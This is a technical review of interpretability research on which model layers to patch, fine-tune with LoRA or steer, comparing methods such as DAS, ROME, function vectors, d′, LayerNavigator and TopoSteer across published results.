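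Choosing one location can speed up the search by at most a factor equal to the number of locations. On a toy network that adds binary numbers in four steps, guided DAS reached the same IIA as full DAS, 0.991, in 15.2 seconds instead of 54.7, a 3.6-fold speedup out of a possible 4. On Gemma the speedup was 20-fold out of a possible 26, and it should be larger for models with more layers.

Almost all of the lost accuracy on Gemma is in the position variable. The drop from 0.922 to 0.881 is about as large as the variation between repetitions, so it may be chance. It could also come from the two repetitions in which patching chose layer 19. A cautious researcher could train at the best three layers instead of one. At a minute per subspace, this would take roughly 65 minutes, an eighth of the time for the full search.

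### Two surprises in the same results

Methods without training can be slower than trained ones. PLOT without training took 68 minutes, while a learned mask on principal components took 15 and reached practically the same mean IIA. Most of PLOT's time must go into searching within the chosen layer, since the guided version chose its layers in a few minutes. For each variable, the search tries up to 1,120 combinations of piece size, number of pieces, strength and matching settings, which at 200 pairs per combination is up to 224,000 patched runs.

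The matching also doesn't need optimal transport. Chang and colleagues tried an ordinary patching sweep, which scores each site directly by the IIA of its patch. In the version of PLOT that copies blocks of the state's own numbers, the sweep took 24 minutes and reached a mean IIA of 0.853, against 49 minutes and 0.833 with optimal transport. Summarising the patch effects differently raised the optimal transport score to 0.862, but the run still took 41 minutes. Researchers who only want a shortlist for DAS can probably use the simple sweep.

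The letter variable shows that a high score can be weak evidence for a particular layer. Full DAS chose layer 20 and guided DAS chose layer 24, yet their average IIAs were 0.870 and 0.869. The full search had also trained at layer 24, so the two layers must have scored nearly the same, and small differences between the calibration pairs could determine which layer the search selects.

Layer 24 is the model's second-to-last layer, so a high score there does not show when the model looks up the letter. The whole-state patch had an IIA of at least 0.965 in every repetition. Training lowered the score on the letter. PLOT without training reached 0.958, well above both versions of DAS, perhaps because DAS overfitted its 200 training pairs.

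Guided DAS needs whole-state patches to give different results at different layers. On the RAVEL pairs these patches always fail, so the shortlist would be arbitrary. Patching smaller pieces of all layers from the start might avoid this problem, but on Gemma it took about two hours and gave a lower mean IIA than choosing the layer first. The mean was 0.60 when the pieces were blocks of the state's own numbers and 0.84 when they were principal components.

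### Patching to decide which layers to fine-tune

Two studies from 2026 instead use interventions to narrow down which layers to adapt with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix, while the original weights stay fixed. Researchers usually apply it at every layer. Here, the best layers are the ones that give the highest task accuracy when adapted.

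*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) studies Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a model with 40 layers. When the model answers a medical exam question correctly in English, it gets the same question wrong in Arabic 29.6 percent of the time. The researchers replaced the state in the Arabic run with the state from the English run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap closed. The patch closed almost none of the gap below layer 24, but more than 80 percent of it at layer 24.

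They found a second boundary by turning the states at each layer into next-word predictions and comparing the Arabic predictions with the English ones, which diverged sharply from layer 34. The two boundaries gave five candidate windows: layers 1–24, 24–40, 1–34, 34–40 and the whole model. They trained LoRA in each window with five learning rates and kept the window that did best on held-out questions. Training in every window included an additional loss that pulls the Arabic predictions at layer 34 towards the English ones.

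| Layers with LoRA | Mean accuracy on four Arabic multiple-choice tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5 |
| 1–24 | 60.0 |
| 24–40 | 51.7 |
| 1–34 | 62.2 |
| 34–40 | 46.6 |
| All 40 | 59.5 |

The window that performed best ends at the second boundary, not at the one found by patching. Training the layers where the patch worked, from 24 upwards, left the model worse than before. This makes sense because, if the upper layers produce the right answer from an English state, the fault lies in how the lower layers build the Arabic state, and those are the layers to train.

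The advantage over training all layers is also inconsistent. On the test that matches the training data, the two scored 62.1 and 61.9 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. When all windows used the same learning rate, layers 1–34 led by five points on one of the other tests and were within a point of the full model on the remaining three. On Llama-3.1-8B, where patching put the boundary at layer 18, training layers 1–18, layers 1–28 or the whole model gave nearly the same mean accuracy, about 42.6 percent.

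The ranking also changed with the task. Layers 24–40 did badly on multiple-choice questions but better than layers 1–34 on open questions (38.1 against 29.7 percent correct) and in patient dialogues (76 against 64 percent).

The patching took 2 minutes and 10 seconds on one A100 GPU. The whole diagnosis took 3.63 GPU-hours, nearly all of it spent answering the exam questions in both languages. Patching reduced the search from 820 possible windows of neighbouring layers to a handful, but it made the training longer than the usual practice of adapting every layer. Comparing five windows at five learning rates required 25 training runs, whereas tuning LoRA on the whole model alone would have required five.

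Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, avoid training several candidates. They use a relative of activation patching that needs no source run: they set the output of an attention or feed-forward block to zero and observe how much the probability $p$ of the model's preferred next token changes. The score of layer $l$ is

$$I_l = \text{mean over inputs of } \left( \left|p - p_{\text{attention}_l = 0}\right| + \left|p - p_{\text{feedforward}_l = 0}\right| \right)$$

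Adaptive-LoRA scores the layers, then trains adapters only in the highest-scoring ones, usually about 30 percent of the model's layers. By default, the scoring uses 30 unlabeled inputs. For the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this requires 1,680 altered runs, which took 42 seconds on one A100, while the fine-tuning took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Adapting 8 of that model's 28 layers gave an average accuracy of 59.1 percent on eight commonsense tests, against 56.9 percent for adapting all layers. The main comparison on this model scored the layers with 250 inputs instead of 30. Adapting fewer layers raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points on three other models with up to 3 billion parameters, made no difference on Qwen3-8B, and lowered it by 0.2 points on Qwen3-32B. Over three repeated runs, gains averaged 1.2 to 1.6 points on older Qwen and LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and 0.2 to 0.5 points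 on the two Qwen3 models.

Some of these gains may have little to do with the choice of layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, most of the 1.9-point gain comes from one test, PIQA, where LoRA on all layers scored only 60.6 percent. With smaller or larger adapters in the same layers, it scored 68 to 76 percent, so the 60.6 looks like the result of one bad training run.

A separate experiment compared the selected layers with simpler choices, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Lower is better. The model had 36 layers and learned from Chinese instructions:

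| Layers with LoRA | Selected by score | First layers | Last layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Choosing layers by the score helped most when 12 were chosen. With 4 it was no better than taking the first layers, and with 28 it was worse. Perplexity also kept falling as the number of layers grew, so by this measure adapting the whole model was best. The selection depends somewhat on the inputs used. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, selections from two random sets of 30 inputs typically shared about eight of their ten layers. This seems to matter little, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by only half a point when Zuo and colleagues used between 10 and 100 inputs.

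Adapting 8 of 28 layers makes the adapter 3.5 times smaller but speeds up training much less, because the forward pass still runs through every layer and the backward pass has to reach the lowest layer with an adapter. Zuo and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.08 to 1.13 times when the first layer had an adapter. When they restricted the selection to the upper half of the model and stored the states from the lower half for reuse, three epochs ran about 1.7 times as fast on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On a smaller model, the same restriction raised perplexity by 0.6 percent on code and 1.8 percent on English instructions. *Aletheia* (2026), which selects half the layers by the size of their gradients instead of by intervening, reports a speedup of 15 to 28 percent.

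## Is the layer that patching finds the best layer for changing behaviour?

The layer that patching finds is often not the best layer for changing behaviour, meaning the layer where an edit or a steering vector changes the behaviour most. Patching shows where a model carries the information behind an answer, and many researchers have assumed that the same layer is the right place to change the answer. Results from 2023 contradicted this assumption for editing facts, and later results on steering are mixed.

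### Editing facts in GPT-J

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* first questioned whether the layer that patching finds is the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to justify editing facts in early and middle feed-forward blocks, and their edits worked well. The later study traced 652 facts one at a time in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Edits to this model usually target layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

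If a fact's location determines where to edit it, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that have a strong tracing effect there. To test this, the researchers used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine different layers. One edit, for example, had to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. With $p$ for the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ for its probability afterwards, the success of an edit is

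$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 achieves 0.95 of a possible increase of 0.98, so it scores about 0.97. A layer's tracing effect is the recovery, measured in probability, from restoring five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at the token that gives the largest effect.

The researchers then tried to predict the success of each edit by regression. R² is the share of the variation in success that a regression accounts for:

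| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Adding the tracing effect to the edit layer as a predictor raises the explained variance in edit success by a tenth of a percentage point. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

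The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because ROME averaged above 96 percent success at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably lies between the last layer and the rest. Nearly every layer scores close to the maximum, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain.

Other experiments in the same study left more room. The researchers replaced the original task with four variants, some of them closer to causal tracing:

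| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary prompt | Raise "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Ordinary prompt | Raise the answer that the model gives under noise |
| Erasure | Ordinary prompt | Lower "Spain" |
| Amplification | Ordinary prompt | Raise "Spain" |
| Forcing | Prompt with noise on the subject | Raise "Spain" |

The paper also tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Over all combinations, the choice of edit layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, and the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. It added most when fine-tuning had to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, the task that most resembles tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when success was measured by generalisation to reworded prompts or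 by leaving similar facts unchanged.

The study's explanation is that tracing finds where the states carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change will alter the answer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. In the study's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." One difficulty the study raises with this idea is that swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly, so the point at which information enters the stream ought to matter.

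Tracing was more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Patching can also find the right layer, since patching and ROME gave the same best block in *Behemoth*.

### Steering where patching does nothing

Language models sometimes name a former office-holder even though they have also learned the name of the current one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* that adding a date to the question, such as "As of 2024", often makes the model give the newer name. They copied the state at the last prompt token from the run with the date into the run without it, one layer at a time, and counted how often the model came to prefer the newer name.

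They also averaged the difference between the two runs at the best patching layer and used it as a steering vector. They added this vector at the layer it came from and at a very early layer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the newer name overtook the older one:

| Model | Best patching layer | Patching there | Steering there | Early layer | Patching there | Steering there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
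| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 23 | 72 | 47 | 2 | 9 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 23 | 85 | 54 | 2 | 5 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 30 | 82 | 32 | 3 | 1 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 31 | 82 | 36 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

Patching the early layers changed almost nothing, yet steering worked at least as well there as at the layer where patching had the largest effect. Across the layers Hossain and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between patching and steering success was −0.67 in the smaller Qwen model, −0.82 in the larger one and −0.98 in Mistral. In Llama it was 0.0, because steering worked about equally well at every layer. The paper reports the negative values in its main text but the zero only in an appendix.

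Part of the negative correlation arises because they patched the last token, which is bound to make late layers look best. The peaks in Mistral and Llama lie in the last tenth of the model, which You and colleagues excluded for this reason. Choosing the edge of the plateau instead of its highest point would give a layer between 18 and 23 in all four models.

The advantage of the early layers is also uncertain. With only 32 to 87 test cases per model, the advantage is statistically significant only in Mistral. In a second comparison, on all known cases, steering at the patching peak beat early steering in both Qwen models (52 against 45 percent in the smaller model and 62 against 45 percent in the larger). That comparison was biased towards the peak, because Hossain and colleagues had tuned the steering strength there on the same cases. Only Mistral did better with early steering in both comparisons.

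In this study, an intervention succeeded if it made the newer name more probable than the older one. When the models wrote freely, no intervention consistently made them produce the newer name. Interventions at the patching peak changed the fewest unrelated answers, which the table does not show, so someone who wants few side effects might still choose that layer.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task it would normally infer from examples in the prompt. For each query, they wrote one prompt with ten correct examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and another with the same translations shuffled among the words. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt by changing the model's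 state at the final token.

They tested past tenses in a Qwen model at layer 7 and Spanish translations in a Llama model at layer 8. The reference effect came from copying the correct prompt's state at the chosen layer and again at every later layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The other results are shares of that effect:

| Change at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
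| Correct prompt's state, copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change is the difference between the final token's states on the two prompts. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

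Someone choosing layers by a patching sweep would have rejected both of these, although steering worked well at them. The experiment does not show that steering would work badly at a layer with a high patching effect. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering was strong there, and they did not compare layers.

### Results that favour patching

Function vectors also provide some evidence that patching finds the best layers for changing behaviour. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested them on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight prompt templates, and Nadaf computed a separate vector from each. Nadaf then patched between runs steered with a vector from the wrong template and runs steered with one from the right template, and reports that the layers where patching worked overlap with the best layers for steering.

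The appendix gives a weaker picture:

| Models | Layers where patching began to work | Average best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B, both versions | 14–22 | 13.2 |

The steering layer never falls inside the patching range. In three rows it is close to the lower end of the range, and in the instruction-tuned Llama it is at least 12 layers before it. The best layer also differs between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the base Llama, for example, the best layer for steering towards a country's capital was 6.5 on average.

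The experiment's design may produce some of the closeness between the patching and steering layers. If the two runs use the same prompt and differ only in the added vector, their states are identical before the layer where the vector is added. Patching those earlier layers then changes nothing, so the layers where patching works will tend to start at or just after the steering layer. To find a layer for a new steering vector, a researcher would have to patch between unsteered runs, which Nadaf did not do.

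The strongest support for patching comes from Generative Causal Mediation, a method that selects attention heads. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* to steer behaviours that show only over a long response, such as writing in verse. The method starts from 50 pairs of prompts and the model's responses to them. The prompts in each pair differ in one respect. For example, one might ask for an answer in prose and the other for one in verse.

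The method runs the prose prompt, replaces the output of one head with its output on the verse prompt, and scores the head by

$$\log p(\text{verse response}) - \log p(\text{prose response})$$

Both probabilities are for the whole response in the patched run, so no single word has to stand for verse. The method ranks the heads by average score and steers the top ones.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this choice with two baselines. One picks heads at random. The other trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output and picks the heads whose probes best recognise the behaviour. They steered the selected heads in three ways: adding the average difference in the head's output between the two kinds of prompt, overwriting that output with its scaled average on the target prompts, and using *ReFT*, which trains the intervention.

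For sycophancy, the prompts asked for criticism of a haiku that the user claimed to love or to hate, and steering had to make the response to the admirer more critical. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads:

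| Behaviour and steering method | Heads chosen by patching | By probes | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy, added difference | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Less sycophancy, overwriting | 63 | 62 | 51 |
| Less sycophancy, *ReFT* | 51 | 50 | 40 |
| Verse, added difference | 36 | 15 | 14 |
| Verse, overwriting | 16 | 30 | 10 |
| Verse, *ReFT* | 19 | 17 | 19 |

When steering added the difference to a head's output, patching chose better heads than probes or random choice for both behaviours in all three models, and for verse it more than doubled the success rate. When steering overwrote the output instead, probes chose better heads for verse. This is surprising, because overwriting is the steering method most like patching. Over all behaviours, including refusal, the average success rate was 40 percent for patching, 34 percent for probes and 27 percent for random choice. Attribution patching,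 which estimates the results of patching with less compute, also averaged 40 percent.

These averages understate how well the methods can work, because they include many poor settings. They also understate the differences between the selection methods, because one setting in twelve steers every head, which makes the methods identical in that setting. With good settings, sycophancy on the haiku prompts was easy to reduce, and even steering a random 3 percent of the heads could succeed every time. On a different set of sycophancy prompts, however, the best settings succeeded in only 10 to 30 percent of cases.

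Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering all heads at once often worked about as well as steering the selected ones, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Selecting heads did not reliably protect the model's other abilities. The selections with the fewest heads tended to cause the largest losses on a general knowledge test, while gentle steering of all heads caused little loss. The study shows that patching can find good places to steer, but not that steering must be limited to those places. It also does not test the choice of a single layer, because the selected heads can be in any layer.

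Shih and colleagues built an example in which a natural-sized change at one layer is enough to change behaviour. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write the current position after each one. Part of the position is a value of 0 or 1 that depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the state at the token for this value to encode the opposite value, and left the visible text unchanged.

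The model then computed its next step from the edited value in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another. Random edits with the same number of directions had this effect in about 2 percent of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had replaced a value that the model then used. One would expect patching and behaviour change to agree in this situation, but it may be uncommon in ordinary tasks, because this model had been trained to keep the value at a known token.

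### Why the two can disagree

**Later layers overwrite or move the information.** This explains why Shih and colleagues could restore the answer only by copying the correct state at every remaining layer. After a patch at layer 7 or 8 alone, later layers can still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions and bring the wrong information back to the final token. This also explains why early patches failed in Hossain and colleagues' study, where later layers still read a prompt without a date. But it does not explain why steering at the same early layers succeeded.

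**Steering vectors are much larger than natural changes.** When Shih and colleagues scaled the function vector down to the size of the natural change, it lost nearly all of its effect. The importance of direction differed between their models. In Qwen, enlarging the natural change to the length of the function vector worked at least as well as the function vector, so the one-layer patch had failed mainly because it was too small. In Llama, the enlarged natural change did almost nothing or made the answer worse, so size alone cannot explain the result.

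The vector's size may also explain part of the early-layer success with outdated names. Hossain and colleagues multiplied the average natural change by 2 to 6, depending on the model. States usually get larger from layer to layer, so a vector taken from layer 23 or later is probably very large compared with a state at layer 2 or 3. At the patching peak, a random vector of the same length changed the preferred name in 18 to 31 percent of cases. Hossain and colleagues did not try a random vector at the early layers, so it is unknown how much of the effect there depends on the vector's direction.

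They offer a different reason, that in the early layers, but not at the patching peak, the date shifts the state in a similar direction for every question. A single average vector would then represent the individual shifts well only in the early layers. This would be a good explanation if each layer had received its own vector, but in the table's comparison the vector added at the early layer came from the peak, where the shifts agree least.

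**Patching tests one position while steering acts on many.** This difference isn't needed to explain any of these results. Shih and colleagues patched and steered the same final token and still found a large gap. In the GPT-J study, the mismatch remained when the researchers measured tracing only at the last subject token, the token ROME uses. Generative Causal Mediation steers each prompt position with its own vector, and its good results are consistent with the idea that matching positions helps. But no study here varied only the number of positions while keeping the layer and vector fixed, so position may still matter for vectors that act on a whole response.

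**An optimised edit can make up for a poor location.** ROME computes a new edit for whichever layer it is given, which may be why it succeeded at almost every layer of GPT-J. The same pattern appears among the attention heads. At least one version of Generative Causal Mediation was significantly better than the baselines in 94 percent of 18 comparisons when the steering vector was a simple average difference, but in only 44 percent when *ReFT* trained the intervention.

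Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods for aligning language models to search for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model, even though editing the suspected location had seemed to confirm that it controlled the behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a behaviour resides where the edit was made. A researcher who wants to confirm a patching result by editing therefore has to edit other locations too, with the same amount of optimisation, and show that those edits work less well.

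## Can a score computed from activations alone replace the search?

A score computed from stored activations can often narrow the search for a steering layer to a few candidates, but it is not reliable enough to choose a single layer without testing. In this section, the best layer is the one where steering changes the behaviour most. An activation score takes almost no extra computation because it reuses activations already stored to compute the steering vectors. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much weaker the steering effect is at the layer it selects than at the best layer.

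### The outcome sweep

The natural baseline for a score computed from activations is the outcome sweep. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ran one for five behaviours on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, hallucination and myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, the paper computed one steering vector per layer from 300 pairs of multiple-choice answers. It then tried 22 layers (10 to 31) at five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), for a total of 110 steered runs per behaviour and model, each over 50 questions.

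A sweep over layers has to vary the strength too. Vectors from different layers differ in length, and a layer that looks useless at strength 1 may work well at strength 5. A sweep at one fixed strength therefore ranks the layers partly by how well that strength suits them.

As in a patching sweep, the winning score is partly luck. If all 110 settings had a true accuracy of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the best score on 50 questions would still average about 0.93. Real settings tend to fail on the same questions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a researcher who reports the winning score will still overstate the effect. *Sweep Less, Steer More* therefore chose the layer and strength on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 others.

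Sweeps take a lot of work when the model writes free text, because a person or an automated judge has to assess every response. With 32 prompts per run, 110 runs produce 3,520 responses for one behaviour in one model. Strong steering also tends to produce nonsense, which a judge may mistake for the target behaviour, especially if that behaviour is hallucination. The paper kept only settings where more than 28 of the 32 responses were reasonably fluent.

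*DimSteer* (2026), a tool for adjusting writing style, swept six layers of Qwen3.5-4B using four prompts and three style directions (72 combinations) and found that no layer was best throughout. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent balance between a visible change in style and fluent text, so the developers chose layer 21.

### Separation along the steering vector

The discriminability index, d′, measures how cleanly a layer's steering vector separates the examples that produced it. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the steering vector at a layer and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the midpoint between the two class averages. Each stored state $\mathbf{a}$ gets a position on the line through those averages:

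$$\kappa_{\mathbf{a}} = 2\,\frac{(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

This puts the average of the examples that show the behaviour at +1 and the average of the others at −1. The index divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a class:

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \text{mean}(\kappa^{+}) - \text{mean}(\kappa^{-})\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(\kappa^{+})+\text{var}(\kappa^{-})\right)}}$$

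The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread within each class. Suppose three examples of the behaviour lie at 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 at one layer, with the other class mirrored on the negative side. The variance within each class is 0.24, and d′ is 2/0.49, or 4.1. At another layer the examples lie at −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2. The variance is 0.96 and d′ is 2.0, so the layer with the tighter groups scores higher.

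*Sweep Less, Steer More* expressed the result of each choice as a share of the best achievable gain:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy at the chosen layer} - \text{accuracy without steering}}{\text{accuracy at the sweep's best layer} - \text{accuracy without steering}}$$

On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 percent of the gain. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the one that did best on validation questions recovered 97 percent. These methods took 5 and 15 steered runs, respectively, instead of 110. Even a single layer needs five runs because d′ can't be used to choose how strongly to steer.

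The medians hide some poor choices. In 4 of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the top layer recovered less than 60 percent of the gain. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the chosen layer lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 0.86 to 0.82, although the aim was to raise it. Hallucination was the weakest behaviour overall. The table gives the share of answers that matched it:

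| Model | No steering | Top layer by d′ | Best of top three | Full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Poor separation cannot explain these results. Hallucination had a d′ of roughly 5 to 10 at its best layer, while sycophancy and survival instinct reached only 1.7 to 2.5. Yet for those two behaviours, the best of the top three layers came within 0.06 of the full sweep in every model. A high d′ therefore does not guarantee a sound ranking of layers.

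For free text, the paper obtained contrasting responses by instructing the model to show a behaviour or its opposite. It then built steering vectors from three different sets of states. The choice made a large difference to how well d′ picked the layer:

| States used for the vector | Median gain recovered, top layer (%) | Median gain recovered, best of top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 89 | 100 |
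| Last token before the response | 80 | 99 |
| Last token of the response | 33 | 90 |

The failures on hallucination also depended on how the vector was built. In Llama, with vectors from the last token before the response, the top layer scored 0.44 and the best of three scored 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the full sweep. With vectors averaged over the whole response, the top layer matched the sweep at 0.98.

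The comparison lacks an important control, randomly chosen layers. The sweep had already excluded layers 0 to 9, where steering seldom works, so three random layers from the remaining 22, each with its strength tuned, might also have recovered much of the gain. In all 60 comparisons, the sweep's layer also did at least as well on the test questions as the best of the top three, even where they differed by only 0.01 or 0.02. A layer chosen on separate validation data should sometimes score lower when the differences are that small, so the test data may have influenced the selection and somewhat inflated the reported scores.

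### Adding consistency

LayerNavigator, a method from Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, adds a second quantity to separation. Its score for layer $l$ is

$$S_l = D_l + C_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{B_l}{B_l + W_l}, \qquad C_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \mathbf{v}\right)$$

$B_l$ is the variation between the classes along the steering vector, and $W_l$ is the variation within them. $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is the difference between the two states of pair $i$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of these differences.

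The separation term $D$ is closely related to d′. When both are computed from the same activations and the two classes are equal in size, $D = d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so they rank the layers in the same order. The two layers in the example above have $D$ values of 0.81 and 0.51.

The consistency term $C$ is high if the individual differences point the same way as their average. For example, if two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4), the average is still (2, 0), but the cosine drops to 0.45. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it is not close in direction to either pair's difference.

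*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) checked LayerNavigator against an exhaustive search on yes-or-no questions about personality and goals. For ordinary average-difference vectors, LayerNavigator chose a layer one or two away from the best in 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait. In the ninth, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 23 layers off. It did worse for some other ways of computing the vector. For example, when the vector was the main direction of variation in the data, its choice in Qwen3-14B was 7 to 16 layers off.

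These distances don't show how much of the steering effect was lost. A miss of 23 layers may reduce the effect very little if it is nearly constant across layers, while a miss of two can matter near a sharp peak.

Le and Le also reworded the training examples with synonyms, misspellings and substituted words, then recomputed the vectors and scores. For average-difference vectors, LayerNavigator's choice moved by 0.7 to 6.7 layers on average. In Qwen3-14B, the choice went from 1 or 2 layers away from the best layer to between 9 and 17. Since the choice moved by at most 5 layers in that model, the best layer must have moved considerably too, and the score did not track that shift. Le and Le selected these rewordings to make steering fail, so ordinary variation in phrasing would probably do less damage.

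### The length of a tree

TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, favours layers where the differences between paired examples vary widely. It first rescales every coordinate of the states to a standard deviation of one, so that layers are comparable. It then treats the differences $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ as a cloud of points and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects them all. The score is the total length of those lines:

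$$s_l = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tree}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_1, \dots, \boldsymbol{\delta}_N)} \text{length}(e)$$

With two points, the tree is a single line joining them. Its length is 2 for the first layer, with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and 8 for the second, with (2, 4) and (2, −4). TopoSteer therefore ranks the second layer higher, while LayerNavigator's consistency term ranks the first higher. Shifting all the points by the same amount doesn't change the tree's length, so apart from the initial rescaling, the score doesn't depend on the size of the steering vector.

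The question format also adds to the tree's length. The experiments used yes-or-no questions, so each difference includes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", with a sign that depends on which answer matches the trait. These terms cancel in the steering vector, but they split the cloud into two equal groups, and the tree includes a line between them. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the Yes/No direction for one trait, the same five layers still had the highest scores.

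The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the trait, across six traits, when steering at one layer. "Separation" uses only the first term of LayerNavigator's score. The last column is a variant of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to length one, so that only directions matter.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separation | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
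|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Most of the differences are small. In the two larger Qwen models, all the rules score within 0.7 points of each other, and steering itself adds less than a point. Standard TopoSteer beats LayerNavigator by 2.2 points in Llama-8B but loses to it by 1.0 in Llama-3B. The directions-only variant's advantage is 7.5 points in Qwen-3B but averages only 0.1 over the other four models.

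Nguyen and colleagues write that TopoSteer outperforms LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which include steering at two and three layers. That count matches the directions-only variant, while the standard form wins seven, loses seven and ties one. This fits poorly with the paper's criticism that LayerNavigator's consistency term discards the lengths of the differences, because the better-performing variant of TopoSteer discards them too. The directions-only variant also rewards differences that point in varied directions, which is close to the opposite of consistency.

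### Opposite rankings, both successful

The paper proves that separation and tree length can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the class averages fixed and multiply every example's deviation from its class average by $\sigma$. With $D(1) = B/(B+W)$ as the starting point and the initial rescaling held fixed, the scores become

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}, \qquad \text{tree length}(\sigma) = \sigma \times \text{tree length}(1)$$

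If $B = W = 1$, doubling the deviations lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.2, doubles the tree, and halves d′. The steering vector stays the same because it depends only on the class averages. Real layers also differ in other ways, and the scores sometimes agree on the best layer.

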